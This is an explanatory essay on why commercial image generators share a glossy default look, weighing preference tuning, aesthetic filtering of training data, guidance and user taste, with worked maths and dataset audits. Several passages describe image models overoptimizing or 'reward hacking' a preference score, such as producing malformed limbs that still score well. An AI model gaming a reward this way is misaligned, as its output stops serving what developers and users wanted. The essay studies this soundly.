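# Whether the Glossy Look of Commercial Image Generators Comes from Preference Overoptimization

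## What the glossy look is and how an image generator is trained

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known commercial ones include Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E series and its successor ChatGPT Images, and Google's Gemini image models, nicknamed Nano Banana. People who see a lot of their output often say they can recognise it at a glance, whatever the subject. The glossy look is the set of traits they usually point to: high saturation and contrast, smooth or waxy texture, a blurred background, a centred subject and an idealised face.

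Developers recognise the description too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a July 2025 announcement, promotes a new model as one that "overcomes the oversaturated 'AI look'". Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, a write-up of the same release, lists waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions as features of this look. There is less agreement on the cause, partly because a commercial generator goes through many training stages and almost any of them could add gloss.

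### The traits in one picture

In July 2026 a reviewer asked Meta's Muse Image, Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 for an image of a tired office worker eating instant noodles at midnight. A longer version of the prompt added a messy kitchen, a laptop, dishes in the sink and harsh light from the refrigerator. According to Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, the rooms looked composed, the lighting was handsome, and even the exhaustion looked art-directed. This is one journalist's judgement of a handful of images, but the prompt is a good test because it describes an ordinary scene and doesn't ask for glamour.

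A version of the noodle picture with the whole glossy look would go something like this:

- The colours are richer and the contrast stronger than a camera would record in that kitchen. (Most generators do exceed photographs on both counts, as Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, measured.) The reviewer also saw a warm yellow tint over everything.
- The worker's skin has no pores and the shirt has no weave. *GenShield* (2026), which is about detecting and repairing generated images, contrasts such "too clean" textures with the lens blur and sensor noise of real photographs.
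- The face is sharp and the kitchen behind it melts away, as it would through an expensive portrait lens. A phone would have kept the dirty dishes in focus.
- The worker sits in the middle of the frame. Goree, in *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, describes a Midjourney armadillo that fills the centre third of its picture, with foreground, background and sky dividing the height almost exactly into thirds. Everything in it is sleek, and "even the dirt looks clean".
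- The face is young and good-looking. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), researchers generated 5,984 images, of which 86.5% showed people with lighter skin and 74% people whom raters placed in a younger age group. They built their prompts from a taxonomy of beauty, though, so the figures may not carry over to office workers.

None of these traits is unique to generated images. Goree points out that many of them are rules of thumb for beginning photographers. *MIRAGE* (2025), another work on detection, includes an analysis that describes a clothing model's retouched skin in a real photograph as very similar to generated skin. The glossy look is roughly the look of an advertisement. It needs explaining because the generator has trained on pictures of every sort, yet it produces something like an advertisement when the request is for somebody eating noodles over a laptop.

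### Gloss and errors

The glossy look is distinct from errors such as extra fingers, garbled lettering and impossible shadows. Anyone can check for those errors, but whether smooth skin or a blurred background is a mistake depends on what someone wanted. Researchers who grade generated images tend to assess the two separately. The grading instructions in *GenShield* require separate scores for structure, physics and texture. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) instructs its automated judge of aesthetics to ignore structural accuracy and gives it a checklist that includes unnaturally vivid colour and waxy skin.

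Gloss and drawing errors also vary independently. Some people miss the grain and brushstrokes of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, but it also drew deformed hands, as Xataka's *Ya hay gente nostálgica de la IA del pasado* notes. The three products in the noodle test made few such mistakes but still had the glossy look. Errors still occur, and in *I Turned Jordan Drake Into a Knight Using ChatGPT's New Image Model*, Growcoot (2026) got mangled lettering, see-through camera straps and fingers that seemed to be inside the camera. A developer can therefore spend years improving hands and lettering without changing the gloss.

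### A family of default styles

A generator's default style is the style it produces when the prompt doesn't specify one. Default styles differ between products and change fast enough that complaints from one year may no longer apply the next.

When a Midjourney picture won an art contest in 2022, a newspaper reader commented that it looked like a 1970s prog rock album cover. WIRED's *Why Does AI Art Look Like a 70s Prog Rock Album Cover* (2023) called this perhaps the most precise description of AI art anyone had written. That look is very different from a stock photograph's. Xataka describes a similar change at OpenAI, from the uneven, painterly DALL-E 2 to the saturated and uniform DALL-E 3 of 2023, then to near-total photorealism. The essay *Coarse is Better* compares an old Midjourney v2 image with one from Google's Nano Banana Pro, both made from a prompt for a futurist oil painting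 of electron contours. The old model produced bright red and gold shapes, while the new one produced muted ellipses in a golden frame.

Some recent defaults don't fit the glossy description well. Johnson (2025), in *Google's AI model is getting really good at spoofing phone photos*, thought Nano Banana Pro's pictures looked real because they resembled phone snapshots. ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, drew the opposite complaint to glossiness. TechRadar's reviewer, in *‘The noise patterns are awful’*, asked for smooth gradients and no visual noise but still got fine grain across skies, skin and a studio backdrop. Colour varies as well. Thomson (2025), in *AI systems and humans ‘see’ the world differently*, calls AI images garish, while *CoDA* (2026), which compares large sets of generated images and photographs, reports that the generated images have a narrower, often muted,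 range of colours.

"The look" is therefore a group of very similar default styles, which may well have different causes. An explanation that fits DALL-E 3 may not fit a product from 2026.

### How noise becomes a picture

Most generators with published designs are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. To train one, developers take a real picture $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, which looks like television static. In the common flow version the mixture is

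$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure static). The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the picture's caption, and it has to estimate the direction from picture to noise, $\epsilon - x_0$. A diffusion model usually estimates the noise itself, which comes to much the same thing. Since the developers added the noise themselves they know the right answer, and they can repeat the exercise over billions of pictures.

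Generation reverses this process. The program starts from pure static, gets the network's estimate given the prompt, moves a small step away from the noise, and repeats. The first estimates for the noodle picture are vague because almost any kitchen is still compatible with the static. Each step rules out some kitchens, and after perhaps a few dozen steps only one remains.

This procedure can't fully explain the sleekness, because a network that has learned what film grain looks like can reproduce it. Goree suggests that the procedure is enough by itself, since the model treats small imperfections in texture as noise and removes them. But Krea 2 Large, from the start-up Krea, is also a diffusion model, and Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* lists motion blur and grain among the things the model does best.

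### Where gloss could enter

Most companies publish little about their training, but *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes each stage of Krea's pipeline. The stages are familiar. Krea sells its models on stylistic variety, however, so its remarks about other people's methods deserve some caution.

Developers first train a base model on captioned pictures, a stage called pretraining. They filter the pictures beforehand, often with an aesthetic predictor, a network that scores an image's beauty without using a prompt. If the predictor favours polished photographs, the base model learns from those. Lee and colleagues object that such filters can discard deliberately blurred images as poor quality, and say they used quality scores only to drop the very worst images.

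The captions also affect what the generator learns. At Krea, a separate network writes long captions, and a cheaper one rewrites them in shorter forms. If a caption reads "a woman at a desk" and omits the studio lamp and the retouching, the generator learns to associate that lighting and retouching with women at desks.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small, hand-picked set of images, without a reward. Lee and colleagues use it to push the model toward images they find beautiful, and the taste of whoever picks the set shapes the output fairly directly.

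Preference tuning uses human choices between images. Developers can train the generator directly on pairs of images, making the chosen image more likely relative to the rejected one. They can also train a reward model, a network that predicts which image people will prefer, and use it for reinforcement learning. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Krea trains directly on pairs first, then uses reinforcement learning. According to Cloudflare's catalogue, Krea 2 Large had "softer post-training" (training after the base model) than the smaller Krea 2 model and produces rawer, more textured images. This suggests that post-training may contribute to the glossy look, but the Large model is also more than twice the size, which could account for the difference.

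Classifier-free guidance (or just guidance) acts later, while the finished model is making a picture. At each step it exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes to the network's estimate. Fang and colleagues note that a strong setting often oversaturates the colours and a weak one leaves them washed out.

Distillation trains a model to reproduce a slower model's output in fewer steps or without separate guidance. Any extra colour that guidance gave the slower model's pictures can become a fixed part of the faster model's output. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, FLUX.1 Krea had this kind of training. Krea offers Krea 2 as a base checkpoint, RAW, and as Turbo, which it recommends for "fast, polished" images.

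Finally, many products rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. A product may add a paragraph about lenses and lamplight to "tired office worker", for example. Lee and colleagues warn that a rewriting model can settle into one safe house style, whereas the company Magnific uses this same stage to address sameness. Infobae's *Magnific One añade la dirección de arte a la generación de imágenes* (2026) reports that Magnific blames the sameness of AI images on a lack of direction in users' prompts, and says its new product supplies that direction without any newly trained or tuned model.

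### From choices to a score

A rater who compares two images gives only a click, and a reward model has to turn many clicks into a number for each image. The usual bridge is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If images $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

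Suppose a warm, softly blurred version of the noodle picture scores 1.4, and a version with refrigerator glare and a grey face scores 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.60$, so the model predicts that about 60 raters in 100 will choose the warm one. Training adjusts the network's scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The data do not record why a rater chose a picture.

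A generator trained only to raise that score should make the warm version almost every time, even though 40 of 100 raters preferred the other. This loss of variety, called narrowing here, can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

Reward overoptimization means pushing a measured score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Suppose training continues until the generator makes pictures that score 4 or 5, more vivid than any the raters compared. The reward model is then extrapolating, and its scores may keep rising with saturation after people have started to dislike the results. That gap between the score and what the raters would have chosen is reward-model error. Rater bias, by contrast, is people's tendency to favour the more colourful picture even when asked which one better fits the prompt. The reward model can then predict their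 choices correctly and still steer the generator toward gloss.

Overoptimization happens in image generators. Lee and colleagues found that if they optimized only for aesthetics and prompt-following, the model could learn to make images that look fine at first glance but have extra fingers or malformed limbs. They added a reward model to catch such faults. But those are errors, and showing that the same process makes skin waxy requires separate evidence. Xataka claims that it does, arguing that saturated colour and symmetry win quick blind tests, but cites no study.

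### Four explanations

- Developers tuned their generators too hard against human-preference and aesthetic scores, past the point where people wanted more gloss.
- The training data carry the look, because they are full of retouched, well-lit photographs or because filters selected those.
- Guidance exaggerates colour and contrast while the picture is being made, and distillation then makes the exaggeration permanent.
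- Users like glossy pictures, and developers knowingly gave them what they like.

These explanations can all be true at once. An aesthetic predictor trained on people's ratings can bias the training data toward polished images, guidance can strengthen that bias, and raters can reward the result. A company that sees its customers choose the same images has little reason to change any of this.

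## The case that preference tuning went too far

People who blame preference tuning for the glossy look mostly agree that raters favour polished pictures, tuning exaggerates that taste, and the generator ends up making almost nothing else. They disagree about which step went wrong, and they use "overoptimization" for several different faults.

### Krea's diagnosis

When Krea (2025) released the weights of FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, it also published a post about why generated images look generated. In the post, Krea cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to LoraAI's summary of the post, *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, Krea meant two kinds of measure.

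Some benchmarks, such as GenEval, measure correctness, including whether a picture has the right number of objects in the right places. Krea wrote, in a passage quoted by *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), that "the messy genuine look" of early generators became less of a priority while researchers pursued these benchmarks. A counting test doesn't reward smooth skin, so optimizing for it can explain the glossy look only if the methods that get the count right also happen to smooth the skin.

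The other kind scores appearance. It includes the aesthetic predictor LAION-Aesthetics and the reward models PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. Krea objected that many of these are adapted from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and that they process images at only 224 pixels a side. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 leaves one pixel for every 21. Most of the pores on a face would vanish at that size, so a generator that leaves them out probably scores only slightly lower.

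Krea's most distinctive claim is that tuning a model on "global" user preference is suboptimal. It said it was "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together", and gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Either taste alone would be easy to tune for, but a model tuned on the merged data would satisfy neither user.

Merging raters' tastes could produce a glossy look if the raters agree on smoothness and little else. Suppose half of them choose a photograph over a drawing 80% of the time, and the other half choose the drawing 80% of the time. Together they split 50:50, so a reward model learns no preference between the two. If both halves also choose the smoother of two pictures 60% of the time, the reward model learns that preference, and tuning pushes the generator toward smoother pictures.

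Some reward-model developers remove annotator disagreement on purpose. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to HPSv3, whose developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time and trained only on image pairs with over 95% confidence among annotators. Guo and colleagues object that unconventional tastes would show up in the disagreements this procedure discards.

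Krea bases its claim on what happened when it trained on public preference datasets. Weights & Biases reports that these datasets often introduced symmetry, softened textures and bland composition, and *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), another summary, adds a collapse in colour grading. These observations deserve some weight because they come from people who built a model and looked at its output, but neither summary gives a measurement.

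### How Krea built FLUX.1 Krea

Krea wanted to start from a model that nobody had tuned for looks, and found the available open-weight models too "baked". Black Forest Labs supplied flux-dev-raw, a 12-billion-parameter model it had pretrained and distilled for guidance but not otherwise polished. In its summary, LoraAI describes the model's pictures as varied, ranging from raw to beautiful, and free of the "AI aesthetic", though well below the best models in quality.

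Krea then fine-tuned this model on hand-picked images, along with some synthetic ones from Krea 1. After that, it applied preference tuning, often in several rounds, with a variant of a method called TPO. Krea's annotators labeled the preference data, knowing the current model's weaknesses and working toward a deliberate artistic direction. Krea says it needed fewer than a million images to get good results.

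Krea got rid of the glossy look by tuning on preferences repeatedly, not by tuning less. It reported that overfitting a model to particular styles often works better than aiming for everyone's taste. Krea objects to the preferences other developers use. FLUX.1 Krea therefore gives little support to the view that any strong preference tuning produces gloss.

The release also changed too many things at once to isolate a cause. In the Hacker News discussion of it, which frontpage reproduces, Krea's lead researcher Sangwu Lee credited the photorealism to careful selection of both the fine-tuning images and the preference data. He had also tried a more direct approach, training a small classifier to tell AI images from other images and using it as a reward model, but the experiments were "not too successful". Fine-tuning directly on good photorealistic images worked most reliably. These few early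 experiments don't prove much, but they suggest that the choice of fine-tuning images mattered at least as much as the reward.

Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea performed on par with its closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference assessments. If raters strongly preferred glossy images, a model built to avoid gloss should have scored lower, unless its other qualities made up the difference.

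The independent evidence is informal. *the rise of opinionated models*, a blog post, compared FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's generator by giving both the descriptions that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, wrote of three photographs. OpenAI's portrait had shiny skin and a heavily blurred background, while Krea's had neither. But Claude's description specified "shallow depth of field creating a soft bokeh effect" (bokeh is background blur), so the blur was partly a result of the prompt. The shiny skin is better evidence because the description didn't specify it. On Hacker News, one user who had trained FLUX.1 [dev] and FLUX.1 Krea on the same data found that Krea followed prompts less closely and deformed bodies. Another user wrote that the images still looked AI-generated.

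### Reliability at the price of variety

Sangwu Lee's remarks link the glossy look to overoptimization, which the complaint about benchmarks does not do. He wrote that perfect anatomy is easy if you are willing to "collapse" the model, meaning to confine it to a narrow range of safe pictures. He thought ChatGPT's images had collapsed onto a slightly yellow palette, and that FLUX images "always have this glossy, plastic texture with overly blurry background". He compared this to reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, and to chatbots that have become too nice and too chatty. He said Krea had to compromise between a stable but boring model and a diverse but unstable one.

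He returned to the point in a 2026 talk, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026). He argued that the most reliable way to render a person is to put the most boring average person in the centre of the frame. His slide for the prompt "burning skull" showed four varied skulls from Krea 2 above four near-identical orange ones from OpenAI's generator. But a competitor of OpenAI chose that example, and a product that rewrites prompts could produce equally similar images without any collapse in the image model.

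If he is right, some of the gloss is a by-product of avoiding mistakes. A generator penalized for malformed dishes can avoid the penalty by drawing better dishes or by blurring the kitchen. Smooth skin also has fewer details to get wrong than pores and stubble. This mechanism is a guess, and it doesn't explain the yellow tint, since no one has named an error that the tint prevents.

Gwern's essay *Generative AI mode collapse* makes the general version of the argument. It groups "the Midjourney look" with chatbots' recognisable prose and their odd refusals to write unrhymed poetry, and treats them all as side effects of preference learning, which removes much of a model's diversity. The parallel has some force, because tuning also seems to narrow text models, which have no studio portraits to imitate or blurred backgrounds to exaggerate. But it can't explain why image generators settled on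 gloss rather than some other style, such as woodcuts.

### Televisions in a shop

The case that preference tuning went too far needs a reason why raters would favour gloss. Linus Lee, a writer and programmer, offers one in his essay *epistemic calibration*, which compares a few hundred images from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney v6. He found DALL-E 2 more surprising, especially in its colour, and Midjourney more literal and crammed with detail. By his account, DALL-E 2 had no preference tuning and the newer systems did.

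His explanation starts with an analogy to electronics shops, which set every television on display to its most vivid mode because a duller screen looks bad beside a bright one. Record producers made records louder for a similar reason. He argues that people comparing two generated images will likewise pick the brighter, more colourful and more detailed one, although they wouldn't want every image in the world to look like that. Developers would like to know whether people would prefer a world filled with one model's images or another's. Nobody can answer that, so developers ask people to compare one pair of images at a time.

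Lee's other mechanism is the effect of tuning on those answers. In his idealised picture, a base model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so if 2% of waterfall photographs include a rainbow, 2% of its waterfalls will too. A tuned model learns which outputs earn good ratings and produces them repeatedly. Lee calls these outputs attractors and attributes them to a feedback loop in which the model trains on ratings of its own output.

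Lee says that none of this is rigorous and lists two rival explanations. The systems trained on different data, and DALL-E 2 generated pixels directly while the others work in a compressed representation, which might limit their colours. His theory predicts that tuned models will be hyper-colourful, yet he describes Midjourney's colour as uniform and flat next to DALL-E 2's. A taste for detail should also work against waxy skin, so the theory fits crowded fantasy illustrations better than smooth portraits.

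### What raters are asked

Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) at Black Forest Labs came to a similar view of raters while testing their own products. They observe in *FLUX.1 Kontext* that most benchmarks ask a broad question such as "which image do you prefer?" In their experience, this often favours an "AI aesthetic" of oversaturated colour, excessive focus on a central subject, strong background blur and convergence on similar styles. They call this "bakeyness", and it closely resembles the glossy look.

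To address this, the researchers had raters judge separately, on 1,000 test prompts, which image followed the prompt, which was more aesthetically pleasing, which looked more real and which had the more accurate lettering. They also measured speed. The raters' answers differed by question. Recraft, a rival generator, did well on aesthetics but less well on following prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 showed the reverse.

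This statement is important because it comes from a developer with a lot of rating data and concerns people rather than reward models. If it is right, a perfect reward model trained on the broad question would still push a generator toward gloss. But Batifol and colleagues make the observation only in passing, before describing their method. They also did not eliminate the broad question entirely, since "which image do you find more aesthetically pleasing" could easily favour the same traits. And if people really do prefer these colours, calling them *over*saturated needs an explanation.

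### How a mild taste becomes a uniform look

Lee's attractors follow from the usual goal of preference tuning, even if there is no feedback loop, the ratings are honest, and the reward model is exact.

Developers rarely let a generator chase a score without restraint. The standard goal includes a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before tuning. For a prompt $c$, let $p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)$ be the probability that the earlier model produces image $x$, and let $p(x\mid c)$ be the probability after tuning. With $r(x,c)$ as the reward, training tries to maximise

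$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x\mid c)\,r(x,c) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Collecting both sums under one logarithm gives

$$J(p) = -\beta \sum_x p(x\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}.$$

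The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be its sum over all images, and define

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x,c)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Then $J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $p = p^*$. Tuning therefore multiplies the original probability of each image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Direct preference optimization, the best-known way to train on pairs without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same optimum.

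Suppose that 30% of the base model's pictures for some prompt are vivid and 70% are muted, and that raters choose the vivid picture over the muted one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, vivid pictures score $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.405$ higher than muted ones. Tuning multiplies the initial 30:70 odds of a vivid picture by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of vivid pictures | How often raters choose the tuned model's picture over the base model's |
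|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% | 51.9% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 54.6% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 96% | 56.6% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% | 57.0% |

With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's pictures are slightly more vivid. With $\beta = 0.1$, almost all of them are vivid, even though 40 in 100 raters would pick the muted picture and the reward model correctly reflects that. A $\beta$ of about 0.32 would make 60% of pictures vivid, matching the votes, but nothing in the training objective favours that value. With $\beta = 0.01$, even a 51:49 preference for vivid pictures makes 96% of them vivid. Under the same assumptions as in the $\beta = 0.1$ row, Linus Lee's rainbows would appear in 54% of waterfall pictures instead of 2%.

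The effect is stronger for a cluster of traits. Suppose that each of the five traits in the glossy look appears in 30% of the base model's pictures independently of the others, that raters favour each by 60:40, and that the scores add. The base model produces all five together in about one picture in 400. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tuned model does so in 82% of pictures, so the combination can become the default even if nobody likes all of it.

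These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't describe any product. Companies seldom publish $\beta$, and real training may stop well short of the optimum. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so whether 0.1 is large or small depends on the scale of the scores.

### Three faults under one name

The example also helps to separate the claims that get called overoptimization.

Rater bias is a fault in the votes. If the developer had asked only about fit to the prompt, and the vivid and muted pictures fitted it equally well, the votes should have split 50:50 and the whole 0.405 would be bias. Linus Lee, with his television shop example, and Batifol and colleagues, in their remark, both claim this kind of bias, though the right split is less clear for Batifol and colleagues' broad question. The remedy is to ask a narrower question or to stop showing the images side by side.

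Reward-model error occurs when the reward model's scores don't match human raters' preferences. Suppose that one picture in 100 from the base model is garish, and that raters would choose it over a plain one only 30% of the time. The reward model nonetheless scores the garish picture 0.8 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, garish pictures then make up about 97% of the output. An accurate reward model would have nearly eliminated them. Krea's worry about scorers that see only small images concerns this kind of error. An example from Guo and colleagues may also show it. HPSv3 gave 11.56 to a clean picture and 0.17 to the noisy, badly lit one that the prompt had asked for, but confirming the error would require knowing which picture human raters would choose.

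Narrowing can happen without either fault, as the 60:40 example showed. It is mainly what Sangwu Lee describes as collapse, Linus Lee as attractors and Gwern as a loss of diversity. Developers can reduce it by using a larger $\beta$, by stopping training earlier, or by tuning different models for different tastes, as Krea recommends.

All three end with a generator that makes nearly everything vivid, so you can't tell which one occurred by looking at its pictures.

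### The missing curve

The obvious objection is that "too far" implies a turning point. To show one, a developer would take versions of a generator from successive points in tuning and plot the reward model's score alongside how often fresh human raters prefer the tuned picture to the base model's. Overoptimization would appear as a score that keeps rising after the human preference rate has peaked. Without the human ratings, a critic who says a product went past the peak may only be expressing dislike of the product.

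Neither of the Lees provides such a curve. Sangwu Lee compares gloss to reward hacking but gives no numbers, and Linus Lee compares different products rather than stages of one product. Outsiders would struggle to draw the curve for a commercial generator because they would need its intermediate versions and usually its reward model too.

Some experiments use a second reward model in place of human judges. *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing* (2025) describes a way to steer a finished generator toward a higher aesthetic score while it makes each picture, without retraining it. On 45 prompts about animals, the method raised both the aesthetic score and ImageReward, which it hadn't targeted. This is mildly reassuring, because pursuing an aesthetic score that no longer matched quality might have lowered ImageReward. But ImageReward was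 trained on human choices between images. If it also scores glossy images higher, it would go up whether or not people had begun to tire of the results.

The objection is strong against reward-model error, which predicts that the human line will fall. It is weaker against rater bias, because biased raters would keep choosing the glossier picture and the line would keep rising. It has almost no force against narrowing. In the table, the tuned model's win rate climbs from 50.9% to 57.0% while the muted pictures disappear. A developer plotting that win rate would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop tuning.

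Guo and colleagues attribute aesthetic bias to preference tuning, but say that it "should not be interpreted as a technical failure", because the models are meeting their developers' objectives. They criticize those objectives for serving an imaginary average person.

A better test for narrowing would ask raters to compare whole sets of images, such as twenty from an early stage of tuning and twenty from a late one, made from the same prompts, and say which generator they would rather keep. That would be closer to the question about worlds that Linus Lee thought nobody could ask. Raters might still prefer the glossy set.

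## The case that the training data carry the look

A generator can also pick up raters' taste from its training images, without any preference tuning. Developers might filter the pretraining data with an aesthetic predictor, fine-tune on a small set of beautiful images, or include glossy pictures from older generators.

### How LAION built its beauty score

The best-documented aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that compiled LAION-5B, a list of 5.86 billion captioned web images. Its founder, Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes training models to predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The predictor doesn't work on the pixels. CLIP, the caption-matching network, turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and the predictor takes a weighted sum of them:

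$$s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + b.$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The first version learned from about 5,000 ratings, all of them for AI-generated images. For the second, which became the standard, Schuhmann combined three collections. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where they came from:

| Collection | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
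|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 201 |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

About 60% of the images were contest photographs from 2012 or earlier, and 34% came from early image generators. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Schuhmann kept the simple weighted sum because he liked its rankings best, although some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately.

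Contest members voted on how good a photograph was for a theme, and photographs for unpleasant themes such as fear tended to score lower. A predictor trained on these votes may therefore mark down a photograph of a tired worker under refrigerator light because of its subject, even if the picture is good. Voters also disagreed about unconventional photographs, but LAION trained on the average vote, which hides that disagreement.

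### What the score selects

LAION scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published subsets above various cut-offs. About 600 million scored 5 or more, and the Stable Diffusion team trained version 1 on them. Only 12 million reached 6, and 625,000 reached 6.5.

How many images pass the cut-off depends on the version of the predictor. By LAION's counts, 15% of English-captioned images scored above 6 with the first version and 0.5% with the second.

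Most companies have stopped describing their data, so it is hard to say how much this predictor has influenced today's commercial generators. But the predictor is still in use. The Meituan LongCat Team (2025) says in *LongCat-Image Technical Report* that it discarded images scoring below 4.5 when preparing data for LongCat-Image, an open generator. That cut-off keeps about half of LAION's English-captioned images.

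Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on LAION's own data and on two art collections. In LAION's data, images whose captions mention women scored above 6.5 more often than expected by chance, and images whose captions mention men did so less often. On WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly modern artworks, cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the images but 73% of those that scored at least 6.5. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 reached that score, compared with only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher.

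The predictor must measure more than photorealism, the label Taylor and colleagues suggest for it, because the Metropolitan Museum's photographs had a lower median score than its European paintings (5.40 against 5.73). Above 6.5, LAION's data drew more on sites where independent artists and photographers show their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, so the top tier isn't simply stock photographs.

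The audit covers subjects and styles but doesn't measure saturation, blur or skin texture. Krea addressed the look more directly in its post about FLUX.1 Krea, calling the predictor highly biased toward women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. A predictor with those biases would favor most of the traits that make up the glossy look, but Krea gave no measurements to support the claim.

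*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) suggests that the LAION predictor doesn't simply reward brightness. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in small steps. The predictor tended to score the original highest and to penalise lightening as well as darkening. Altering the rest of the picture instead of the skin had a similar effect.

The two findings are compatible, since the predictor may give high scores to photographs that were already bright and lower scores to those brightened afterwards. On faces made by SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the same predictor gave higher scores to darker skin, so its scores on generated pictures don't reliably predict which real ones it selects. Xu tested only skin lightness and body width, so the result doesn't apply to smooth skin or blur.

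Goree averaged many images pixel by pixel to look for the effect of photographic taste in the generators' output. In the Midjourney average, the top third is blue around the edges, suggesting that the horizon often falls on the line that photography manuals recommend. The average of real photographs lacks this band. But Goree also reports no band for the "less aesthetically constrained" generators, and the other two in the comparison were Stable Diffusion and an older system, BigGAN. Of the three, only Stable Diffusion is known to have trained on LAION's filtered data, so the band probably has another source.

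Some filters that don't select for beauty could still make a model's pictures smoother. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba's generator was trained without images that had "overly complex textures", which the report associates with noise. Such a filter could also remove clean pictures of gravel or knitwear. However, Lee and colleagues also remove images with extreme textures from the early stages of training Krea 2, and grain is among the things its larger model does best. The LongCat team limits illustrations, cartoons and similar images to about 0.5% of the pretraining data, because too many of them early on teach the model simplified patterns and make its photographs less realistic.

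### Keeping the top tenth

One objection to this explanation is that photographs on the web aren't glossy on average. Many of LAION's images come from online shops and ordinary websites, so a model that reproduces the look of its training data should produce plenty of dull, evenly lit pictures.

The reply is that filtering can make a set of photographs glossier than the web it was drawn from. Suppose 50 of 1,000 web photographs are glossy, and a predictor scores them one standard deviation higher on average than the rest, with the scores in both groups following bell curves of the same width. If only the 100 highest-scoring photographs are kept, they include about 36% of the glossy ones but fewer than 9% of the plain ones. The filtered set then has 18 glossy photographs out of 100, up from 5% before filtering.

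Stricter cuts raise it further:

| Photographs kept | Glossy share |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Top 25% (roughly the cut for Stable Diffusion 1) | 12% |
| Top 10% | 18% |
| Top 1% | 36% |
| Top 0.026% (LAION's 6.5 cut-off) | 63% |

The starting share and the gap between the groups are invented, but the example shows that the reply has a limit, because a mild filter can't make a rare look dominant, however biased the predictor is. If 50 of 1,000 photographs are glossy and the predictor ranks all 50 first, they still make up only half of the top 100 and a fifth of the top 250. So if gloss is uncommon on the web, the filter that Stable Diffusion's developers used could have made it more frequent but not nearly universal. That would take much stricter selection, which developers apply when they choose images for supervised fine-tuning.

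### Two thousand beautiful images

Meta's generator Emu is the classic case. Dai, Hou and colleagues (*Emu*, 2023) pretrained it on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuned it on just 2,000. Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score and the number of likes, cut a pool of billions of images to 200,000. Trained annotators cut those to 20,000, and specialists who knew the principles of photography picked the final 2,000.

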